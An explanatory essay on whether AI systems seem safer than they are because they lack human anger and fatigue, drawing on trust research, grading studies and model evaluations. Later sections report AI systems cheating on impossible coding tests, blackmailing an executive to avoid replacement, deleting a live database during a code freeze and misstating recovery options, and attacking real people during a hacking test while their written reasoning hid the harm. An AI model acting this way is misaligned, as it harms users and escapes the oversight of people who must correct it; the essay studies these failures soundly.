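# Do AI systems feel safer than they are because they lack human anger and fatigue?

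## The question and the argument behind it

People often recommend artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems on the ground that a machine does not get angry, tired, drunk or bored. The plainest examples come from driving. Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, advertises technology that "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted". *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an article from the industry advocacy group NetChoice, opens with the 12,429 people who died in alcohol-impaired-driving crashes on American roads in 2023 and presents autonomous vehicles as the way to end such crashes. Both also cite road safety records, which are a different sort of evidence because they count crashes from every cause. The fact that a machine does not drink or tire rules out only the crashes that drink and fatigue cause.

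The absence of anger and fatigue may also lead people to think an AI system is safer than it is. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and the psychology of risk have studied parts of this question for decades, often as part of research on trust.

Grading student work offers a concrete comparison. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) analysed marks from a large American public university that uses Canvas, a program for submitting and grading assignments. The fiftieth to sixtieth pieces in a grader's pile scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, a loss of two points on a test where marks typically spread ten points either side of the average. Comments on the later work were more negative and less polite, even for the same score, and students asked for regrading more often. The drop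 also appeared where graders worked in roughly random order, so weaker students at the end of the alphabet cannot explain it. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but graders who were generous early on may also become stricter later, and the records do not separate the two effects.

A program that scores each essay on its own is not affected by the essay's position in the pile, but it makes other errors. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) gave about 5,300 essays to six large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and compared their scores with those of human raters. The models gave higher scores than people did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors. Because the study used human scores as the standard, it shows that the models disagreed with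 people, not that the models were wrong. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. University of Georgia researchers found a related problem when a model graded science answers, according to Route Fifty's *AI could make grading faster for teachers* (2025). The model credited students with understanding how particles move when nothing in their written answers showed it. Its accuracy was 33.5% without a rubric written by people and just over 50% with one.

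A case from Massachusetts shows that a system can make such errors and still perform well on average. In 2025 an automated grader gave wrong scores to roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school tests, fewer than one in 500, according to Boston.com's report, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state blamed a temporary technical issue. A district administrator reread one essay that had received zero out of seven and gave it six. A mistake of that size is hard to attribute to fatigue. People were already rescoring 10% of the essays as a check, but a teacher in Lowell raised the alarm after comparing her students' essays with their scores.

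### Felt safety and actual risk

The question depends on a distinction made by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), who wrote in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that a person can have either without the other. For AI, *felt safety* is how unlikely or how mild a person judges harm from a system to be. *Actual risk* is the measured or best-estimated probability and severity of harm from the system in stated conditions. The conditions matter because risk varies with them. An automated grader, for example, has one error rate on short essays and another on long ones, so a single figure for the grader holds only for a particular mixture of the two.

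Schneier also proposed that feeling and reality converge when people notice whether the two match. To notice, people need enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion, and strong emotion must not cloud their judgment. Rare failures supply few examples. At the Massachusetts rate, a school that sent in 300 essays would expect fewer than one wrong score, so most of its teachers could use the system for a year and see no errors. Their confidence would be based on real experience, but they would learn almost nothing from it about the kind of essay the system scores wrongly.

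### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most later work builds on the account of trust in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See of research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is a behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or entering the machine's mark in the register.

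Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the intention leads to action only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't fully trust, as when a teacher with sixty essays and one free evening accepts scores that she half doubts. Her reliance would be a poor measure of her trust and an even poorer measure of her felt safety, because felt safety belongs with the beliefs at the start of the chain. Studies that ask people how much they trust a system therefore measure something different from studies that count how often people accept its answers, and their results may differ.

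*Trust calibration* is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is, situation by situation. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capability, which leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, restate the idea for newer AI as the difference between a system's perceived and actual trustworthiness.

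Calibration involves more than being right about a system overall. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in a system's capability produces only a small change in the user's trust. They also add *specificity*, which can be functional or temporal. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's capability from one moment or situation to the next. Many users lack the knowledge this requires. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) say that calibrated trust requires a mental model of the system that includes where it fails, and that people without one rely on prior attitudes and surface cues.

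*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when one's own judgement or a check would have given a better result. *Automation bias* is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow automated advice or to assume nothing is wrong because the system gave no warning. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) attribute this bias to the authority people grant to automation, which leads them to follow its advice instead of checking for themselves. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm in favour of a person who performs no better, often after seeing the algorithm err.

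### The argument and what would refute it

An *emotional failure* is a human error that a state such as anger, fear, fatigue or boredom causes or makes worse. Fatigue is not an emotion, but the usual argument groups it with the others. A *machine failure* is an error that arises from the way people have built, trained or deployed an automated system. With those terms, the case for thinking that AI feels safer than it is has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

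1. AI systems lack certain human failings.
2. They have other failings.
3. People credit them with the absence of the human failings and overlook the others.
4. So felt safety exceeds actual safety: people judge harm from AI to be less likely or milder than it is.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote that machines cannot get "fatigued or frustrated in the way that humans do". They argue that AI errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their number or severity. They also suggest why people might overlook such errors. Everyone has a lifetime's practice in guessing when other people will slip, and institutions have built protections on that knowledge. Casinos, for instance, rotate their dealers because long stretches at one task lead to mistakes. A supervisor who has learned to look for signs of tiredness will find none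 in a program.

A system whose work deteriorates under long use or hostile treatment, as a person's does, would be evidence against the claim that AI lacks the human failings. Nobody would need to show that the system feels anything, because people who rely on a program that gives worse answers late in a long session are no better off than they would be with a tired adviser.

Refuting the claim that AI has failings of its own would require showing that machines err on the same cases as people and with the same warning signs. A low error rate would not be enough, since a system can fail rarely and still fail where no competent person would. The evidence on automated graders suggests that they do have their own failings. Mathew and colleagues found them too generous with one kind of essay and too harsh with another, which would not have happened if the models were simply better or worse versions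 of a human rater.

It is harder to test whether people credit AI systems for lacking human failings and overlook the failings the systems do have, because this is a claim about causes. High trust in a system proves little by itself, since the user may have watched it work well for years. An experiment could describe the same system to two groups and tell only one that it never tires. If both groups then gave the same estimates of harm, the missing failings would not be what makes the system feel safe. The premise would also be wrong if ordinary users could name the kinds of case on which a system fails. Psychologists have proposed reasons why they might not be able to, including the machine heuristic (a mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective and accurate because they are machines) and human projection (predicting where an AI will fail from what people find easy or hard).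 According to Lucas and colleagues, people commonly assume that an unfamiliar machine is perfect, and their trust drops quickly once they see it make a mistake. The premise could therefore be true only of new users.

Testing the conclusion requires comparing the harm people expect from a system with the harm it causes, measured on the same scale. If people expect as much harm as the system causes, or more, the conclusion is false for that system. A comparison with human performance would not settle the question. An autonomous car may crash far less often than a human driver but still more often than its passengers suppose. They would then be right to prefer it to a human driver, even though they underestimate its risk.

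The conclusion also does not follow strictly from the premises. People may overlook every specific way in which a system fails and still overestimate the risk because of a vague dread of machines. They may also underestimate the risk for reasons unrelated to anger and fatigue, such as a product's convenience or its maker's persuasiveness. Evidence that people underestimate the risk therefore does not by itself show that they do so because AI systems lack anger and fatigue.

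### A worked example

Suppose a tool fails on 2% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones, and one case in six is unusual. Its overall failure rate is (5/6 × 2%) + (1/6 × 20%) = 5%. A user who has learned that figure and expects it to hold for both kinds of case would see the following over 600 cases.

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Failures the user expects | Failures that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
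| Routine | 500 | 25 | 10 |
| Unusual | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 600 | 30 | 30 |

The user is exactly right about the total, but the expectation is 3 percentage points too high on routine cases and 15 points too low on unusual ones. In Lee and See's terms, the trust is accurate on average but has no resolution, because the same level of trust covers two very different levels of capability.

The absence of fatigue could encourage this mistake. A tireless tool performs as well in the tenth hour as in the first. That is no evidence that it performs equally well on every kind of case, but people could easily assume that it does.

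Suppose the user, working alone, errs on 8% of both routine and unusual cases. A user who compares this with the tool's overall error rate of 5% will hand everything to the tool and end up with 30 errors. One who distrusts the tool and does all the work by hand will make 48. The best policy is to use the tool's answers on routine cases (10 errors) and the user's own on unusual ones (8 errors), for a total of 18. The first user makes 12 more errors than that through overreliance, despite having estimated the tool's overall error rate correctly.

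An average failure rate also becomes unreliable when the mix of cases changes. If the same tool moves to an office where half the cases are unusual, its failure rate rises to 11%, even though the tool hasn't changed. A user who knew only the 5% average could not predict this, but one who knew the two separate rates could calculate it in advance.

All of these gains depend on people recognising an unusual case when they see one, but a case that is unusual for a machine may look ordinary to a person. A short, thin essay doesn't look hard to mark to a teacher, yet it belongs to one of the two groups on which the language models and the human raters disagreed.

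## Whether AI systems are free of anger and fatigue

Someone who says that an AI system never gets tired or angry could be denying any of four things. The first is the fatigue that work and lack of sleep cause in a living body. The second is a loss of quality over a long task or conversation, whatever the cause. The third is internal states that work like emotions, arising where a person would feel the emotion and affecting behaviour in the same way. The fourth is emotional language, such as an apology or a complaint, with or without such a state behind it.

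Taken literally, the claim that AI systems are free of anger and fatigue means that they have no emotional states or bodily fatigue. This is compatible with emotional language, such as the apologies that chatbot users have probably seen. Listeners may well also assume that quality holds up over long sessions, because steady work is the practical benefit of not tiring. Most research on these questions concerns large language models, and its results may not hold for the software that drives a taxi.

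### Long conversations

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether language models do worse when a user explains a task bit by bit. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task, such as writing Python code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each instruction into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the whole task in one message, either as the original instruction or as a list of the pieces. They ran each version ten times on each of 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

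In one of the arithmetic problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours, and must then abandon a figure that is already in the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details and offered full solutions too early, then relied on those solutions even when they were wrong.

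Average performance was 39% lower in the piecemeal conversations than with the full instruction. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they retained 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models kept most of their ability in the piecemeal conversations but became much less dependable. The researchers had each model attempt each instruction ten times and called its 90th-percentile score its aptitude. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

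This has a different cause from human fatigue, though to a user it may feel like working with a tired assistant. When the researchers split the same tasks into two to eight pieces, the two models they tested were already unreliable with two, which is too few messages to tire a person, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. The researchers also tried ending conversations with a message that listed everything the user had said. On four of the tasks, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 59 to 77, but the model scored 91 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The earlier exchange still lowered the score after the model had all the information.

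This makes sense given how language models work. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The model works from the text of the conversation, including its own earlier answers. Starting a new conversation removes that text, but pausing the old one overnight would change nothing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses the term *context pollution* for a model's tendency to rely too heavily on its previous responses, which spreads errors from one turn to the next. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean.

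Developers can train much of the problem away, so it is a machine failure rather than a fixed limit like the human need for sleep. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks given in pieces after training that used its own answers to the full instructions as a guide.

Newer models still have the weakness. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on 750 questions that required combining several facts. Scores fell by 17% when the questions arrived in pieces. When the models could also use a document search, scores fell by 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages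 and by 16.3% if it used only the latest. Eight of the ten were open models of modest size, so these averages are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Two other studies looked at conversations that move on to new requests. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight turns of programming work. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and for five of the six models the largest losses came at the second or third turn. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 between the opening question and the first follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain some of the fall. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini dropped sharply and then levelled off, but a Llama model got worse at every turn. Of these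 results, the Llama model's decline is the most like a person gradually tiring, but only 40 of the 238 conversations lasted to the final turn.

### Errors that build up in a document

Work can also get worse over time without any change in the system that does it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation, and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files. Any difference in content between the original and final versions is an error. After ten pairs of edits, three leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

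Each edit took place in a new session, so only the files carried over. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points out of 100 in the first pair of edits and 0.6 in the tenth. A tiring worker would show the opposite pattern, although the losses may have shrunk partly because less intact content was left to damage. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, ending with a score of 91.4 on those of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 on those of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the session raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8.

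About 80% of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, and the work in between was nearly perfect. A short trial could therefore mislead even a careful user. GPT-5 scored 91.5 after two edits but 48.3 after twenty, and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 91.1 to 64.1.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the experiment a stress test and points out that commercial systems can limit the damage by checking their work. Python files lost less than 1% on average. Models are also improving quickly. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with a score of 14.7, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5.

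### Representations that work like emotions

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and keeping track of a character's anger or fear makes it easier to predict what the character will do next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for signs of such tracking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

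As a model processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers, its activations, from which it computes what to write next. To find the pattern for desperation, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character was desperate. They recorded the activations for each story and averaged them. They did the same for 170 other emotion words, among them "angry", "tired" and "bored", and subtracted the average across emotions:

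desperation vector = mean activation for desperate stories − mean activation across all emotions

The researchers then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. This left a vector, a list of numbers that marks a direction in the space of possible activations. The more a model's activations point in that direction, the more active the vector is.

To test whether such a vector merely detects emotional words, the researchers used messages that were identical except for a number, such as the dose of the painkiller Tylenol a user reported taking. The activity of the emotion vectors changed with the dose, so they were responding to the message's meaning and not only its vocabulary.

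The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model worked, a technique known as steering. At a strength of 0.05, the addition is 5% as large as a typical activation. A negative strength subtracts the vector.

In one experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no legitimate solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test inputs. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the desperation vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. Cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% when they did the same with the calm vector.

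Another experiment placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering it toward desperation at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, while steering it toward calm at the same strength reduced it to zero. Slight steering toward anger made blackmail more common. Under strong steering toward anger, the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage, as an enraged person might.

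In one coding run with added desperation, the model cheated without any sign of emotion in its text. A supervisor watching for an agitated tone would have missed the cheating.

Ordinary users don't steer a model by adding vectors to it, but the desperation vector also became more active without steering as the model failed one test after another. Versions of the blackmail scenario in which the vector was more active also tended to produce more blackmail. This suggests that the vector plays some part in the model's normal operation. The experiments don't establish whether an abusive user would make the model's work worse.

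Steering shows that a pattern of numbers affects what the model writes, but none of this shows that the model feels desperate. A chess program might play more defensively if someone raised the number it keeps for how exposed its king is, but that would be no reason to think the program was afraid. The vectors also differ from human emotions. The same vector becomes active for a fictional character, for the user and for the assistant whose part the model plays. It also changes with the passage at hand, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state, but they accept that their methods could have missed one. They use the term "functional emotions" and take no position on whether language models have experiences.

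### The Replit agent that "panicked"

Emotional language is weaker evidence than a steering experiment, as a case from July 2025 shows. The technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose software builds programs from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the working system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it said it had "panicked" and admitted running commands without permission, in a reply quoted by Tom's Hardware. The agent attributed the panic to database queries that had come back empty.

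The word describes a familiar human failing, in which someone sees something alarming, acts too fast and makes matters worse. It may not describe what caused the deletion. The agent produced its explanation afterwards, under questioning, and human writing is full of people explaining their mistakes this way. The agent also made a false statement that was easier to check. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it himself. Replit's own documentation, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback feature that covered database changes. If the agent was wrong about a documented feature of its own platform, its account of its internal workings deserves even less trust. (An entry in an incident monitor, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent, which conflicts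 with Fortune's report.)

Research on emotion vectors makes the word "panic" harder to dismiss entirely. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a "panicked" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 became active when an interface was stuck or data looked wrong, such as when a search returned no users. The empty queries in the Replit case are similar. But to show that something like panic caused the deletion, researchers would need the agent's activations from just before the command and a test of whether suppressing the pattern prevented the deletion.

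Replit responded by changing the agent's access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Even a calm agent could have deleted the same data with the original access. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an agent's claims instead of relying on them.

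### Which human failings are absent

Software does not get drunk or physically tired. Length alone also does not put a task beyond language models. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the evaluation organisation METR showing that the length of task leading models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026.

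Language models have a functional counterpart to fatigue: their output can get worse over a conversation. The decline can begin at the second message, and starting a new conversation can undo much of it. How people set up a system therefore matters. For example, the order of essays could affect an automated grader if it marked a whole class in a single conversation. Anger and desperation also have functional counterparts, at least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they change how often the model cheats or makes threats. These models lack the bodily side of anger and fatigue, but their behaviour can show similar failings.

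Boredom is harder to judge. Maldaner and colleagues had agents watch simulated websites and respond when something happened, such as a message arriving. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never came, and an agent passed only if it was still watching when the simulation ended, after ten minutes by default. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of these tasks when its only way to wait was a command that paused it for a set time. According to the logs, it failed by stopping early and reporting that it hadn't found the event. With a tool that watched the page and responded to changes, the same model passed at least 95%.

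The early stopping has a simpler explanation than impatience. After each pause the agent has to decide again whether to continue, and every decision is another chance to stop. Something like boredom may also have been involved, since a bored security guard would also do better with an alarm, but the pass rates alone are not enough to tell. It is also unknown whether any of these systems feels bored, angry or tired.

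## How machine failures differ from human ones

People can often guess where another person will go wrong. Schneier and Sanders explain why. Human errors tend to fall at the edge of what someone knows, and they cluster, so a student who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. Errors become more common when people are tired or distracted, and people who are out of their depth often say so. Anyone who supervises people also relies on what they say they would do to get some idea of what they will do. Supervisors rely, too, on different people making mistakes on different cases, so a colleague can often catch what the first person missed.

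In a January 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders argued that language models do not make mistakes the way people do. They wrote that model errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The model also sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The essay gives examples rather than measurements, and parts of it fit the models of late 2026 less well than those of early 2025.

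### Where the errors fall

Recent evidence indicates that AI errors cluster, despite earlier claims that they do not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions use pictures, but the errors were still far from evenly spread.

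*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and solved none of the puzzles in 11 of the 17 types. Claude Fable 5, which does well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%.

Machine errors cluster in places where a supervisor used to working with people would not think to look. A person who could not count the loops in a drawing would be unlikely to do advanced mathematics, yet Kelly and colleagues set failures of this sort beside AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They call the uneven boundary between what models can and cannot do a "jagged frontier". A supervisor could still learn to check anything that depends on a picture,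 but only from test results or from watching the system. Intuition can mislead here, because Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

If a person succeeds at an easy task once, they will probably succeed at a similar one later. An adult who can count four mugs today can count five tomorrow. Kelly and colleagues tested whether this holds for AI models by grouping questions into families of four close variants and asking each question repeatedly. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every attempt at every variant. Each of the five succeeded at least once on every family, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a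 lack of ability.

These figures don't measure error rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts, and on which a failure would look absurd. Small error rates still add up in longer work. If a job needs ten such judgements and the errors are independent, a model that gets each one right 97% of the time will finish the job without a mistake only 74% of the time. One good demonstration therefore proves less than it would with a person, which is one reason Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question more than once.

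### Admitting ignorance

Schneier and Sanders had good reason to write in early 2025 that models rarely signal ignorance. A test called AA-Omniscience, which appeared later that year, measures this. The testing company Artificial Analysis explains in *Intelligence Benchmarking* that the current version has 3,000 factual questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search. A wrong answer cancels a right one in the net score, and declining to answer does not change the score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, which means the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

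The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

By October 2026 this rate varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

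A low rate does not mean that a model knows more. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what a user would see after asking 100 of these questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon declines half the questions and is rarely wrong on the rest, much like a careful person who knows their limits. The company removed questions that most models could already answer, so all three models would make fewer errors on ordinary questions.

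Hesitation is therefore a useful signal from only some models, and users need to know whether theirs is one of them. An update can also change how useful the signal is. The rate rose between Argon and Carbon, and again between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a user who had learned to rely on a model's "I don't know" could be misled by its successor.

Knowing when to decline a factual question is only one kind of self-knowledge. *CogGym* (2026) compared people and models on published psychology experiments and found that models gave overconfident judgements where people's answers were more graded.

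### Warning signs

A tired worker yawns, slows down or gets irritable, and a supervisor may notice before the work suffers. Models can also get worse during a task, as the experiments on long conversations and repeated edits showed, but their prose usually stays fluent. Even the model that Sofroniew and colleagues steered toward desperation could cheat without a change of tone.

Some warning signs exist, but they are in the task rather than in the model's manner. A supervisor can see that a document is long or that a user is explaining a job bit by bit. Inconsistency is harder to anticipate, because a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and get the same question wrong on the next.

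Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which could let a supervisor see more of their thinking than of a person's. A serious incident in 2026 shows how far supervisors can trust that written reasoning.

### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. The task covered a simulated network, but the model also tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The test conditions were unusual because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's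 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the most serious case in a simulation with no internet access. The model was working from a summary of its progress, which the researchers edited to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the target.

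With about four additions, the model's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the task. Yet the model kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear in just three. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be under test, which makes its restraint weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

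Some researchers suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the details of the training needed to check this. If they are right, asking a model what it would do mainly measures how it answers questions.

The models' written reasoning gave only partial warning of the attacks. Between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor evidence that its target was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the software's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Someone reading this reasoning would find a justification for the attack instead of a warning, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this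 makes misconduct harder for monitoring systems to catch.

People also act against their stated values and make excuses for it, but an interviewer has some idea of what makes a person more likely to do this, such as money, fear or loyalty. A long technical task with a goal at the end seems to have been enough to make these models do it.

### When every copy fails together

A *correlated failure* occurs when many copies of a system fail on the same kind of case. Suppose a thousand clinics each examine one scan a day, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If the clinics use different doctors whose errors are independent, they average 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 errors a day. If they all use one model that misreads every scan on 1% of days and none on the other days, they still average 10 errors a day.

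The two arrangements differ in how much the daily total varies, which the standard deviation measures:

independent doctors: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3

one shared model: 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99

Independent doctors would make between 7 and 13 errors on most days, with an error-free day about once every 23,000 days. The shared model would make no errors on 99 days in 100 and a thousand errors on the remaining day.

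This greatly affects how safe people feel, even though the average harm is the same in both arrangements. Staff who see about ten errors a day across the clinics know that errors happen and can study them. The shared model has a 37% chance of making no errors in its first hundred days, and if it does, its users could reasonably come to think of it as faultless.

Second opinions also lose their value when clinics share a model. If two doctors each misread 1% of scans and their errors are independent, the chance that both misread the same scan is one in 10,000. With a shared model that has the same error rate, the chance is one in 100, because the second clinic gets the same wrong answer as the first.

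Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Kelly and colleagues found that one model can give different answers to the same question, so even a thousand copies would not always fail together. But a weak link is enough to matter. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two clinics, the standard deviation of the total is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ))

| Correlation between clinics (ρ) | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
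|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice by comparing two clinics, makes the total ten times as variable.

Shared failures can be easier to detect, because finding one can reveal the rest, as happened with the Massachusetts essays. A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, which is much faster than retraining a thousand doctors.

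### Whether different models fail together

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

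Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the firms were right to reject them. But those the models misjudged lost most of the benefit of applying to more than one firm.

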